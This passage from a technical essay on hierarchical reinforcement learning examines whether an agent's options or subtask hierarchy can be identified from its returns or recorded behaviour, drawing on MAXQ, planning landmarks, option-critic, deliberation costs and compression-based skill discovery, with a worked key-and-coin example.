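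The impossibility rule applies to signals about a finished agent, but not to how quickly the agent learned, because options affect what it tries while learning. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) trained agents in a grid of four rooms. An agent with doorway options available everywhere from the start learned more slowly than one with no options. The goal was inside a room, and whenever the agent chose a doorway option at random, it ended up at least five steps from the goal.

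Learning speed does not always reveal the hierarchy either. In another experiment, the agents started with very high estimates of the value of every action, which made them explore thoroughly. One agent had no options, another learned its doorway options during training, and a third had ready-made options, including one that led to the goal by the best route from anywhere. All three learned at the same rate. Jong and colleagues explain that when an option is the best choice, it is worth exactly as much as the single action it would take next. Even with that option, the agent still has to try all the worse actions often enough to rule them out.

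### When the options are restricted

So far, we have assumed that a hierarchy can contain any options. When a designer restricts them, hierarchies can differ in the best return they allow, so the return becomes more informative. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares options with "feudal" systems, in which a manager sets goals for a worker. Options can match the best flat policy, but a feudal system may fall short of it because each level learns to reach its own goals instead of maximising one overall objective. Some skills, such as driving in a circle, don't have a goal state.

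Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, analyzes how much such restrictions can reduce the return. In his MAXQ method, a programmer specifies the subtasks, including where each one ends and which others it may call, and the agent learns a policy for each. In one example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them, with a reward of −1 for every action and 20 for the delivery. From one starting position this takes ten actions, so the undiscounted return is 20 − 10 = 10.

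MAXQ divides this 10 into −2 for fetching the passenger (one move and the pick-up) and 12 for the rest of the task. If the subtasks were instead the drive to the passenger and everything from the pick-up onwards, the parts would be −1 and 11. We need to know the subtasks to calculate the parts, and we cannot infer the subtasks from the total alone.

Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of optimality:

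- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all policies that are consistent with the given hierarchy.
- A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

His example is a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room. Each move has a reward of −1. The return for the rest of the journey is −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door. One subtask, *Exit*, ends at either door, and the programmer has declared both doors equally good. Suppose the robot starts two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one. The recursively optimal policy takes the lower door because it is nearer, for a return of −2 − 6 = −8. The hierarchically optimal policy takes the upper door, for a return of −4 − 2 = −6.

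The programmer can remove the difference by giving *Exit* an extra reward of −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower one. The totals are then −4 − 2 = −6 for the upper door and −2 − 6 = −8 for the lower one, so the best policy for *Exit* is to take the upper door. But the programmer must know in advance what each door is worth. Recursive optimality has the advantage that the robot can reuse the same *Exit* policy wherever it has to go next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the programmer gives a subtask only the relevant information about the wider task, such as the destination.

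A return rules out only the hierarchies that cannot produce it. In this world, a return of −6 would rule out the robot that treats both doors as equally good, but it would not distinguish a robot with the corrected *Exit* subtask from one that has no subtasks and takes the best route.

Restrictions also mean that a tie inside a subtask can affect the total return. If the robot starts three moves from each door, both doors are equally good for *Exit*, but the upper one leads to a return of −5 and the lower one to −9. Dietterich points out that different solutions to a subtask, all equally good locally, can change the problem that the level above has to solve. His algorithm breaks ties by an arbitrary fixed order of the actions so that it settles on a single policy, but a different order could give a different policy.

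### What every plan has in common

Some facts are true at some point in every plan that solves a task, whichever hierarchy produces the plan. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) calls these facts landmarks. In the key-and-coin world, any plan that gets through the exit includes moments when the agent holds the key, when it holds the coin, and when it is at the junction with both.

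This definition covers bad plans as well as good ones. In one example, a traveller can get from city A to city D either through E or, on a longer route, through B and C. The shortest route goes through E, but E is not a landmark because the longer route avoids it. Optimal plans can therefore share features that are not landmarks.

Hoffmann and colleagues also define orders between facts. One fact is "necessarily" ordered before another if it is always true immediately before the other becomes true. Holding the key, holding the coin and being at the junction are all necessarily ordered before going through the exit, so the agent has to be at the junction with both items immediately before it exits.

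They also define a weaker "reasonable" order, which puts one fact before another if the reverse order would mean undoing and redoing something. For example, it makes sense to move block D to its final place before stacking block B on it. The agent can fetch the key and the coin in either order without losing the first item, so neither kind of order applies to them. In this world, the landmarks and their orders leave open the same choice as the return does.

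Some researchers also count combinations of facts as landmarks. In *The More the Merrier?!* (2020), which compares methods for finding landmarks, a landmark can require several facts at once or any one of them. "At the junction with only the key, or at the junction with only the coin" is a landmark of the second kind. Every plan makes one of the two true, depending on which item the agent fetches first.

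Landmarks do not determine where options begin and end. The agent with one skill passes through the same landmarks as the agent with three options, but it never stops at them. A designer could require an option to end whenever the agent reaches a new landmark, but the cut would then depend on which facts the designer counts as landmarks. The three landmarks from the start of this discussion leave one of the 16 cuts for each plan, which is W / E-E / W / N when the key comes first. Adding the either-or landmark makes the agent stop after its second move too, so every option is one move long.

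Planning programs use landmarks both with and without subtasks. Hoffmann and colleagues turn landmarks into intermediate goals and have an existing planner solve the problem one piece at a time. In tests on eight kinds of problem, two of three planners became consistently faster and the third became faster on about half, but the plans were usually slightly longer. As with the robot and its two doors, the quickest way to the next subgoal can be a poor start for what follows. *The LAMA Planner* (2014) describes a program that searches for the original goal throughout and uses landmarks only to estimate which states are promising.

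Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard in general as deciding whether any plan exists. No known method solves all such problems efficiently, so they use a faster test. To check a fact, they remove every action that could make it true and assume that facts stay true once they become true. If the goal is still out of reach, the fact must be a landmark. For instance, without the action that picks up the key, the agent can never open the exit, so holding the key is a landmark. The test never accepts a false landmark, but it can miss real ones. According to *The More the Merrier?!*, most methods find only some of the landmarks, in order to stay efficient.

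### Comparing sets of subtasks

So far, two hierarchies have counted as either equivalent or not, but subtasks learned from data rarely match exactly. *Hierarchical Subtask Discovery With Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Earle, Saxe and Rosman, 2017) proposes a way to measure how close two sets of subtasks are.

Their agent faces many tasks in the same world, which differ only in how much it earns for finishing in different places. For each task, they calculate the desirability of each state, a positive number that increases with the best return available from there. They arrange these numbers in a matrix Z, with one row per state and one column per task. Then they look for two matrices D and W, with no negative entries, whose product DW is close to Z. Each column of D represents a subtask, and W gives the weight of each subtask in each task.

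The factorisation of Z into D and W is not unique. For example, there may be two states and two tasks, with rows of Z equal to (3, 1) and (1, 3). At least two choices of D and W then have Z as their product. Setting D to the identity matrix and W to Z gives one subtask for each state, while setting D to Z and W to the identity matrix gives one subtask for each task.

Earle and colleagues call two sets of subtasks "pseudo-equivalent" if the sum of squared differences between their matrices is below some threshold ε. They describe this as comparing the columns of D after scaling, but their formula for a class of equivalent subtasks compares the products DW. In the small example, the squared differences between the two versions of D sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10 before any scaling, while the products are identical. Comparing the products is closer to behaviour-equivalence, because two sets of subtasks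 then count as the same if they represent the tasks equally well, whereas comparing the columns of D tests whether the subtasks themselves are similar.

Pseudo-equivalence does not sort hierarchies into separate classes as F and J do. With ε = 1, the one-entry matrices [0] and [0.9] are pseudo-equivalent, and so are [0.9] and [1.8], because each pair has a squared difference of 0.81. But [0] and [1.8] have a squared difference of 3.24, so they are not pseudo-equivalent.

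Sets of subtasks can also look different and still be closely related. In a building with several rooms, Earle and colleagues' method finds subtasks that correspond to whole rooms, whereas other methods typically choose doorways. They also show how to find the doorways from the room subtasks. Each state has its own mix of these subtasks, and the mix changes most sharply at the doorways.

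## Where the comparison with rewards holds and where it fails

The ties between hierarchies suggest a short argument about training:

1. Training on outcomes selects agents by their returns.
2. Many hierarchies share the best return.
3. Therefore, training on outcomes does not determine which hierarchy an agent ends up with.

Both premises are idealisations.

### Training that stops early

Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. What an agent learns then also depends on where it started, how it explored and when training stopped. In Jong and colleagues' grid world, for example, agents with different options learned at different speeds, so some would have performed better than others if training had stopped early.

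This can make the result of training predictable. Suppose an agent in the key-and-coin world tries five-move plans in a fixed order, with west before east and east before north, and keeps the first one that succeeds. It will always fetch the key first. If it tries east before west instead, it will always fetch the coin first. The reward is the same in both cases, so we can predict these results only because we know the search order.

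The argument therefore holds if its conclusion is about what the returns determine, but it does not show that the hierarchy is unpredictable. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues say that if a learned reward is used in a world with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some solutions over others.

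Stopping early doesn't remove the ties either, because splitting, merging or renaming options leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, even when that behaviour is bad. For example, an agent that wastes one move on the locked exit has a six-move plan with a return of 0.590. If options can remember what has happened since they started, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to cut that plan into consecutive options, all with the same return.

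### Agents with limited capacity

The second premise assumes that an agent can carry out any hierarchy perfectly. But an agent with little time to plan may do better with some options than with others. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as agents of this kind. Each person has a set of options, which includes all the single actions, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices among them. For example, someone crossing a city might choose between walking and taking a taxi, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest.

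The available options then affect the return. Suppose the key-and-coin agent is at the junction with only the key, and β = 10. Going east has a Q of 0.81, trying the exit 0.729 and going back west 0.6561. (These values assume optimal behaviour afterwards, whereas Cundy and Filan's also allow for later mistakes.) If the agent can choose only single moves, it goes east about 60% of the time. Adding the option *fetch coin* gives it a second way of going east with the same Q, so it goes east about 75% of the time. Its average return from this point rises from 0.768 to 0.784.

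Some of the earlier ties disappear for such an agent. Adding the option *walk in circles* made no difference before, but a noisy agent will sometimes choose it. Renaming an option still changes nothing. The remaining differences shrink as the agent gets better at choosing. With β = 100, *fetch coin* raises the average return by only about 0.00001. The premise is therefore closest to the truth for capable agents on easy tasks.

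Memory limits can have a larger effect, since the pieces of a problem may fit in a language model's context when the whole does not. These limits rule out hierarchies that need too much context, but many others may fit.

### Three meanings of "identify"

"Identifying the hierarchy" could mean predicting which hierarchy training will produce. This is a question about a learning process, and we could investigate it by training many agents from different random starting points and looking at which hierarchies they learn. They might all learn the same one or a range of different ones.

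It could also mean finding out which hierarchy a finished agent uses. The agent with three options and the agent with one skill make the same five moves but run different programs, so this question has an answer for them, but we can't find it from a recording of their moves. The question may have no answer for some other systems, because a neural network that computes each move directly from the current state may contain nothing that corresponds to an option.

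Or it could mean finding the correct way to divide the task, regardless of what any particular agent does. This requires a standard of correctness, which the reward doesn't supply. Qiu, Zheng and Zhang (2024) propose one in *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery*. They argue that subgoals act as selections, because recordings contain only the actions that people chose to reach their subgoals. They define the subtasks of a set of recordings as the smallest set of options that could have generated it. If the recordings show different behaviours in the same state, such as turning left and turning right at a crossroads, those behaviours must belong to different options.

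In the key-and-coin world, this definition's answer depends on how we describe the states. If the state includes what the agent is carrying, the plan has only one move for each state, so a single option is enough. If the recording shows only the agent's position, the agent goes west, east and north from the same junction at different times, which requires three options. Even then, the definition doesn't determine where each option stops. The second move could belong with the first or the third, and the fourth with the third or the fifth, so there are four ways to cut the plan if each option runs once.

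Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. Suppose that 99 out of 100 training runs produced the three-option agent. That would be good evidence that the next run would produce it too, but the hundredth agent might still use one skill, and the three options might not be the best way to divide the task.

### Is there a true hierarchy?

Skalse and colleagues assume that a true reward, R*, generated the data. The data may leave many candidates, but only one is correct, so a rule that picks any other is wrong. In training on outcomes, the designer already knows the reward but lacks a hierarchy. There is no hierarchy to recover before training, so a rule for choosing among tied hierarchies may or may not be useful, but it can't be false. The situation resembles IRL only when we ask about a trained agent that does have options.

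The true reward is also an idealisation, so the contrast is only partial. Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier examples of natural preferences that no reward function can express. They also distinguish using IRL to make a machine imitate an expert, which requires only that the inferred reward helps, from using it to understand the expert, which requires the expert's true intentions. We can make the same distinction for hierarchies, since a designer needs one that works, while an inspector needs the one the agent is using.

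Hierarchies are simpler than rewards in that a complete hierarchy determines its flat policy by definition. To derive behaviour from a reward, an observer also needs a model of how the agent plans, and that model may be wrong. An observer who knows only a hierarchy's options needs such a model too, to guess how the agent chooses among them.

### Lists of what remains ambiguous

For most kinds of data about rewards, Skalse and colleagues list exactly which changes to the reward the data cannot detect. For exact comparisons of complete episodes, they prove only that certain changes are undetectable and leave open whether there are more. Other work identifies further data that would help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing a maximum-entropy agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments,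 can determine the reward up to a constant.

There seems to be no comparable list for options. Merging and splitting options can turn any hierarchy into any other with the same flat policy, but only if options may be arbitrarily complicated, and this result does little more than restate what it means to have the same flat policy. A second discount factor would not help identify a finished hierarchy either, because the hierarchy's moves no longer depend on the discount.

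The nearest result is probably in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020). Zhang and Paschalidis consider an expert whose options follow known formulas with unknown parameters. The observer sees one long sequence of states and actions, with no labels for the options. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the current parameters to estimate how likely each option was to be running at each moment, chooses new parameters that best fit those estimates, and repeats. They prove that with enough data, a good enough starting guess and several technical conditions, the estimated parameters are very likely to be close to the expert's true ones.

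One of those conditions, called "identifiability", requires each update near the true parameters to have a unique best answer. The theorem therefore assumes part of what we want to know. It also assumes that the observer knows how many options there are, and that the expert takes every action, chooses every option and stops in every state with positive probability. This last assumption excludes the deterministic agents in the key-and-coin world.

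They tested the method on an expert that moves among four states in a row, with one option for heading to the left end and one for heading to the right end. The method estimated three parameters from recordings of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, and the error fell exponentially at first. Even in this test, they could not verify one of the theorem's conditions. Swapping the names of two options usually gives an equally good description of the expert. Here, no choice of the three parameters does so, because the formulas give the option called "LeftEnd" a special stopping probability at the leftmost state. The paper does not discuss this.

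Related research tries to infer hidden actions instead of hidden options, for example from a video of a game that doesn't show which buttons the player pressed. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, proves that if the recordings are labelled by player and the players' policies differ enough, the data determine the actions' effects and each player's policy up to the names of the actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) shows that without such assumptions, a learner can ignore the actions. If the player always does the same thing in the same state, the learner can predict every next frame from the current one alone. Similarly, a deterministic agent's moves can be predicted without knowing its options. Neither result covers options, which last for several steps and have to end at some point, but Schur's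 suggests that variety in the behaviour might help to identify them too.

### Does an invisible difference matter?

We can use ambiguity tolerance to test, one use at a time, whether the difference between two hierarchies that earn the same return matters. A use tolerates the ambiguity if all the hierarchies that the data cannot distinguish would serve it equally well. Skalse and colleagues apply this idea only to rewards, so the following judgements about hierarchies are new.

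| Use | Is the return enough? | Is a full record of the moves enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring well on the same task | Yes | Yes |
| Reusing the options on new tasks | No | No |
| Letting a person check sub-answers | No | Only partly |
| Predicting behaviour after the environment changes | No | Only in situations the agent has already met |

If the goal is to score well on the same task, the objection is right. Any hierarchy that achieves the best return will do, and looking for the "real" one would waste effort.

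Whether an agent can reuse what it has learned depends on how that learning is divided into options. Suppose a new task starts at the junction with the key already in hand. The first agent can run *fetch coin* and then *leave*, which takes three moves and earns 0.81. The second agent's only skill requires empty hands, so the agent cannot start it and earns nothing unless it learns something new. Klissarov and colleagues describe research in which options transferred between tasks more effectively than single actions. Qiu and colleagues report that their learned subtasks helped an imitation learner with new tasks in a simulated kitchen.

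Checking sub-answers depends on where the options end and what they are meant to achieve. The first agent can report to a person after its first, third and fifth moves, while the second has nothing to report until the end. A person with a record of the second agent's moves could still check that it was holding the key after one move, but could not tell whether it had finished a subtask or was partway through one. They would have even less to check if the agent were a language model whose intermediate calls were hidden. Whether people would find more errors if they had more opportunities to check is a separate, empirical question.

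How well we can predict the agents' returns in a changed world depends on what changes. If the exit's reward doubles, both agents' returns double to 1.3122. If the coin moves one square east, the first agent needs seven moves and earns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, while the second misses the coin and earns nothing. This resembles Skalse and colleagues' result that a reward can fit one world perfectly and be almost unconstrained in another. With hierarchies, the unconstrained part is how the options behave in situations that never came up in the original world.

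### When the reward and the hierarchy are both unknown

An observer usually knows neither a person's reward nor their options, and a mistake about one can lead to a mistake about the other. In Cundy and Filan's example, a taxi driver works one square east of a landmark called B and knows the way to work so well that the easiest way to reach B is to drive to work and then go one square west. An observer who assumes that people plan one move at a time may conclude that the driver likes the square where they work.

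For each possible reward, their method adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of options that could have produced the observed moves. It then combines this total with a prior, which is the probability assigned to that reward before any data are observed. They tested the method on a version of Dietterich's taxi world, a 5 × 5 grid in which up to five squares were free to enter, and the observer had to work out which ones. There were about 6.7 million possible rewards.

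When the method was given the driver's options, it continued to assign high probability to the true reward as more journeys were added. The standard method, which assumes there are no options, assigned the true reward less and less probability as the data grew, because its model of the driver was wrong.

Cundy and Filan then hid the options from their method too. They specified only that the driver had at most three, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks, which allows roughly 700 sets of options. After five journeys, and with the correct value of β, their method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard method gave it less than 0.03.

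This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for hierarchies with the same flat policy. A noisy driver with different options takes different routes, so the routes give evidence about the options. The test also excluded most of the ambiguity in advance, because every option led to a destination by the best route and the rewards could differ only in which squares were free.

The observer would have a harder problem if rewards could be arbitrary. Skalse and Abate note that any policy that takes every action with positive probability is Boltzmann-rational under some reward. So if an agent's next move depends only on its current state, a suitable reward can explain its behaviour without any options. For example, the agent with *fetch coin* went east 75% of the time because it had that option. An agent without options would look the same at that junction if going east were worth an extra 0.069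 (ln 2 divided by β) to it. Longer options can leave evidence that such a reward does not explain, because the agent's next move may depend on which option it started earlier.

The problem is harder still if the observer also has to learn how the agent plans. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that when an observer infers the reward and the planning model together, and prefers the pair that is simplest overall, there are always degenerate solutions. In one of them, the agent has a reward of zero and simply makes the moves the observer saw it make.

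Cundy and Filan also tested their model on people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. Given a player's first few clicks, the model had to decide which of two articles, equally far from the current page, was the player's target. Adding options for navigating to well-known pages, such as "United States" and "Europe", raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%. The model fitted best with about 150 options. The higher accuracy suggests that people plan partly in terms of familiar pages, although the improvement is small and a method with hand-crafted features did better. It isn't evidence for these 150 options in particular, since Cundy and Filan chose them by how often each page appeared in the training data, and another set that predicted the same clicks would have scored equally well.

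Inferring the options in this game would have taken too much computation for their method, because the number of option sequences that fit a path and the number of possible sets of options can both grow exponentially. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses EM to learn a hierarchical policy and a reward together from recordings without option labels. EM is used to find the policy and reward that make the recordings most probable, so, as with Fox and colleagues' method, the recordings cannot settle which of several equally well-fitting explanations is right.

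## Preferring simple hierarchies across many tasks

When several hierarchies earn the same reward, a designer can choose the simplest. The designer can do this during training, by penalising complexity, or afterwards, by looking for the simplest description of recorded behaviour. Training on returns alone does not favour simple hierarchies, and the options it produces can shrink until they are useless.

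### Options that collapse

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn a whole two-level hierarchy from returns. The designer chooses only the number of options. Training adjusts the options' policies, their stopping rules and the higher-level policy together to raise the expected return.

To train the stopping rules, the method compares two values each time the agent reaches a state s. Q(s,o) is the expected return from continuing with the current option o, and V(s) is the expected return from letting the higher-level policy choose again. The difference, A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s), is the option's advantage. Training makes the option less likely to stop in s when the advantage is positive and more likely to stop when it is negative.

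The learned options can look sensible. In a grid of four rooms, they tended to stop near doorways, although no one had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent also recovered faster than two agents without options.

But the rule does little to make options last. If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest available Q, so the best option has an advantage of zero and any worse option has a negative one. Training can then shorten options but never lengthen them, and errors in the estimated values will sometimes shorten even the best one. Eventually every option may last a single move. If the higher-level policy sometimes picks a worse option, V(s) drops below the value of the best one, so the best option has a positive advantage and training lengthens it. An option that is best everywhere can take over the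 whole task. Researchers call both outcomes option collapse. Neither necessarily lowers the return, so training on returns does not correct them.

### Paying to switch

Options do not raise the best achievable return, so *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) justifies them by limited computing time. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one that is already running takes little. The proposed remedy is therefore to subtract a "deliberation cost" η from the reward whenever the agent switches options.

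Long options spread this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average cost per step is η(1 − γκ). With γ = 0.9, that is η for κ = 0, where the option always stops after one step, 0.55η for κ = 0.5, and 0.19η for κ = 0.9. In training, the cost adds η to the advantage, which lengthens an option even if it is slightly worse than the alternatives. Harb and colleagues report better scores and more interpretable options in Atari games.

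The cost depends on where one option hands over to another. The flat policy leaves this out, so the cost can separate behaviour-equivalent hierarchies. In the key-and-coin world, we can apply it to the 16 ways of cutting the plan W-E-E-W-N. Harb and colleagues discount the cost like a reward, so a handover costs 0.9η after the first move, 0.81η after the second, 0.729η after the third and 0.6561η after the fourth. The end of the episode is free because no new option has to start. With η = 0.01, some of the results are:

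| Cut | Handovers | Total cost | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-E-E-W-N | 0 | 0 | 0.6561 |
| W-E-E-W / N | 1 | 0.0066 | 0.6495 |
| W-E / E-W / N | 2 | 0.0147 | 0.6414 |
| W / E-E / W-N | 2 | 0.0163 | 0.6398 |
| W / E / E / W / N | 4 | 0.0310 | 0.6251 |

All 16 cuts have different totals, so the penalty breaks every tie among them. The single skill ranks first for any positive η. The agent with *fetch key*, *fetch coin* and *leave* ranks tenth, partly because discounting, which has nothing to do with keys or coins, penalizes late handovers less than early ones. The penalty does not break the tie between the single skill and another single skill that fetches the coin first, which also scores 0.6561.

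Restricting the options changes which cut has the lowest cost. If an option's policy can depend only on the agent's position, the plan needs at least three options, which leaves the same four cuts as Qiu and colleagues' definition. Of these, W-E / E-W / N has the lowest cost. The agent fetches the key and comes back, fetches the coin and comes back, then leaves. This is a reasonable way to divide the task, but its selection depends as much on the restriction as on the cost.

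When switching improves the agent's behaviour, the cost can outweigh that improvement rather than only break ties. In Liu and Jing's grid world, for example, a large enough cost could make the agent that has to finish each subtask score better than the faster agent that may reconsider at every step, so the designer has to choose η carefully. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a learned cost that depends on the state and the current option. The designer no longer has to pick a number, but the rule for learning the cost then determines which hierarchy is preferred. The same issue arises when a language model incurs a cost for each call it delegates.

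### Compressing recorded behaviour

In *Learning Options via Compression*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) start from recordings of an expert, as Fox and colleagues do. Earlier methods choose skills to maximise the likelihood of the recordings, an objective that Jiang and colleagues call "underspecified". Either one skill for each whole recording or one skill for each move can reach the maximum.

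Their model labels every step of a recording with a skill and marks the steps where a new skill begins. Each skill has its own policy and stopping rule, so someone who knows the skills can rebuild a recording from a list of their names in order. Jiang and colleagues ask how long that list has to be. An efficient code gives common skills short names: a skill that accounts for a fraction p of all choices gets a name of length −ln p, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The average length of a name is the entropy of the skills, H = −Σ p ln p. If a recording contains n skills on average, the average message length is

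n × H.

Training makes this product as small as possible while keeping the likelihood above a set threshold.

When the recordings always show the plan W-E-E-W-N, the single skill again gives the shortest message. There is only one name to send, so the entropy and the message length are both 0. The three options, used once each, need 3 × ln 3 ≈ 3.30 nats. Three one-move skills for west, east and north would make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the choices. Their entropy is 1.055 nats per choice, so the five choices need 5.27 nats.

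Jiang and colleagues first tested the idea on sequences of coloured frames, without any actions. Each sequence joins six patterns, and each pattern is three yellow, three blue or three green frames, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The task is to find where one pattern ends and the next begins. The two methods compared use the same model, but only one includes the message length.

| | Likelihood only | With compression |
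|---|---|---|
| Negated bound on the log-likelihood (lower is better) | 2868 | 2838 |
| Share of marked boundaries that are real (precision) | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Share of real boundaries that are marked (recall) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Message length in nats | 7.58 | 6.34 |

The two methods fit the data about equally well, since their values in the first row differ by less than the spread between runs of the likelihood-only method, but their boundaries differ more. On a second dataset, where yellow patterns turn purple after certain others, the bounds were 2832 and 2827 and the F1 scores were 0.83 and 0.90. The compression term can also shorten the message too much. In rare cases the message became shorter than any accurate message could be, because the model had stopped reproducing the frames correctly.

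The next test used a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent picks up objects in a given order. The method received 2,000 recordings of an agent collecting three objects, with no rewards and no list of which objects to collect. Jiang and colleagues compared the learned boundaries with when the agent picked up each object. Two likelihood methods, including a version of Fox and colleagues' method, scored an F1 of only 0.32. They had learned skills that last one action, so they marked every real boundary and many false ones. Requiring skills to last at least three steps during training raised their scores only to 0.35 and 0.36. With compression, the score was 0.92.

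The method found the expected boundaries but grouped the segments between them differently from how a person might have. No skill specialised in trees or diamonds. Each picked up the different kinds of object about equally often, and some specialised in a direction, such as objects above the agent.

### Short messages and large vocabularies

The colour data also show that this measure of simplicity can stay the same when the number of descriptors grows. Six patterns with an entropy of 1.055 nats each have a total entropy of 6 × 1.055 ≈ 6.33 nats. If the model instead had a separate descriptor for every possible sequence of six patterns, it would need 3⁶ = 729 descriptors and would send one per sequence. The entropy of that one choice is also 6.33 nats, because the entropies of independent choices add up. This arithmetic is new, but uses the probabilities that Jiang and colleagues give.

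| Each descriptor covers | Descriptors needed | Sent per sequence | Message length | Frames needed to spell out all descriptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3 | 18 | 18.99 | 3 |
| One pattern | 3 | 6 | 6.33 | 9 |
| Two patterns | 9 | 3 | 6.33 | 54 |
| The whole sequence | 729 | 1 | 6.33 | 13,122 |

The message length rules out cuts that are too fine, but not cuts that are too coarse. This holds beyond the colour data, because naming two skills together never takes more nats on average than naming them separately. Jiang and colleagues allowed at most ten descriptors, which excludes the solution with 729 but not the one with nine descriptors for pairs of patterns. The method still found the single patterns with an F1 of 0.99 when the weight on the message length was adjusted automatically during training, so something else in the network or its training probably favours them.

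A complete measure would add the length of the message to the length of the vocabulary needed to read it, following the principle of minimum description length. The last column of the table shows roughly how this would separate the three tied rows. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise only the length of the message. They suggest that neural networks may tend towards simple solutions anyway, and leave direct control of the vocabulary's length to future work.

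*Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed limit with a prior that allows infinitely many options. The prior divides a stick of length 1 among the options. The first option gets a random share of the stick, the second gets a random share of what remains, and so on. Each option takes an average of 1/(1 + α) of what remains, so with α = 1 the options receive 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, on average. The prior therefore favours using a few options most of the time but allows more if the data support them. Villecroze and colleagues report that this performs as well as choosing the number of options by trial and error. Searching for the smallest reward machine that fits a set of recordings reflects a similar preference.

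### What new tasks can separate

Compression gives little reason to prefer one decomposition over another if all the recordings show the same task. With ten kinds of object, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered lists of three different objects and 30,240 lists of five. Ten skills that each fetch one kind of object would cover all of these lists, whereas a separate skill for every list would require 30,960 skills.

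Returns on new tasks can also distinguish between hierarchies, just as watching an agent in several environments can narrow down its reward. This requires the agent to keep its options fixed and relearn only the higher-level policy. The score of a set of options is then the best return that any higher-level policy can achieve with it on each task, averaged over the tasks. Hierarchies that had the same flat policy on the original task can have different scores because their options differ.

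Suppose the key-and-coin agent faces four tasks equally often, all starting at the junction. In the first, it starts with nothing and has to leave through the exit, as before. In the second it starts with the key and in the third with the coin, and the goal is still to leave. In the fourth, it starts with nothing, and the episode ends with a reward of 1 as soon as it picks up the coin. The table includes the handover penalty, with η = 0.01.

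| Fixed options | Average return | Average cost of handovers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill that makes the original five moves | 0.3665 | 0 | 0.3665 |
| One flexible skill that fetches whatever is missing, key first, and leaves | 0.7715 | 0 | 0.7715 |
| *Fetch key*, *fetch coin* and *leave* | 0.8190 | 0.0086 | 0.8105 |
| Single moves | 0.8190 | 0.0163 | 0.8027 |
| The flexible skill and *fetch coin* | 0.8190 | 0 | 0.8190 |

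The skill that won on the original task now comes last, because it cannot start when the agent is already holding something. The flexible skill does better but wastes two moves on the key when only the coin matters. Single moves earn as much as the three options, so only the handover penalty separates them. The pair in the last row wins overall, covering each task with one option. If we kept adding tasks, the agent could keep adding options without ever incurring a handover penalty. As with the colour data, we need to penalise the vocabulary as well as the message.

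If the agents are allowed to relearn their options, those in all five rows can reach 0.8190, so the returns no longer distinguish them. The same happens if every agent can also choose single moves. Jiang and colleagues gave their agents this freedom on new tasks, so an agent with useless skills could in principle have matched the best return eventually. Their experiments compare how quickly the agents learned.

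The differences in speed were large. All the recordings showed three objects, but some of the new tasks required five. When the agent received a reward for each object, a version of Fox and colleagues' method with a minimum skill length needed more than eight times as many steps as the method with compression. When the only reward came after the fifth object, the agent received it only when using the skills learned with compression. The average return was 0.7 with compression and 0 with the option-critic method, which learns its options from the new task's rewards.

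Good boundaries weren't always necessary. Fox and colleagues' method with a minimum skill length had an F1 of only 0.35, but on tasks with three objects it learned about as fast as the method with compression. Its skills stopped in apparently random places, but they usually moved the agent towards objects, which was enough to help it explore.

### Trees from repeated sequences

The skills in these experiments form a single level. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) look for several levels, using the agent's observations but not its actions or rewards. Their method first divides each recording into segments and groups similar segments into skills. The Sequitur algorithm then compresses the resulting sequences, in which each skill is a symbol. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, Sequitur replaces both occurrences with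 a new symbol, and it removes any new symbol used only once. New symbols can contain other new symbols, which gives a tree.

We can apply Sequitur by hand to the moves in the key-and-coin world, and the answer depends on which recordings we have:

- One recording of W-E-E-W-N contains no repeated pair, so there are no subtasks.
- Two recordings of W-E-E-W-N turn the whole plan into one subtask.
- One recording of W-E-E-W-N and one of E-W-W-E-N share the pairs W-E and E-W. These become two subtasks, "go west and come back" and "go east and come back", followed by a step north.

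A mixture of the two plans therefore gives compression a reason to cut at the junction.

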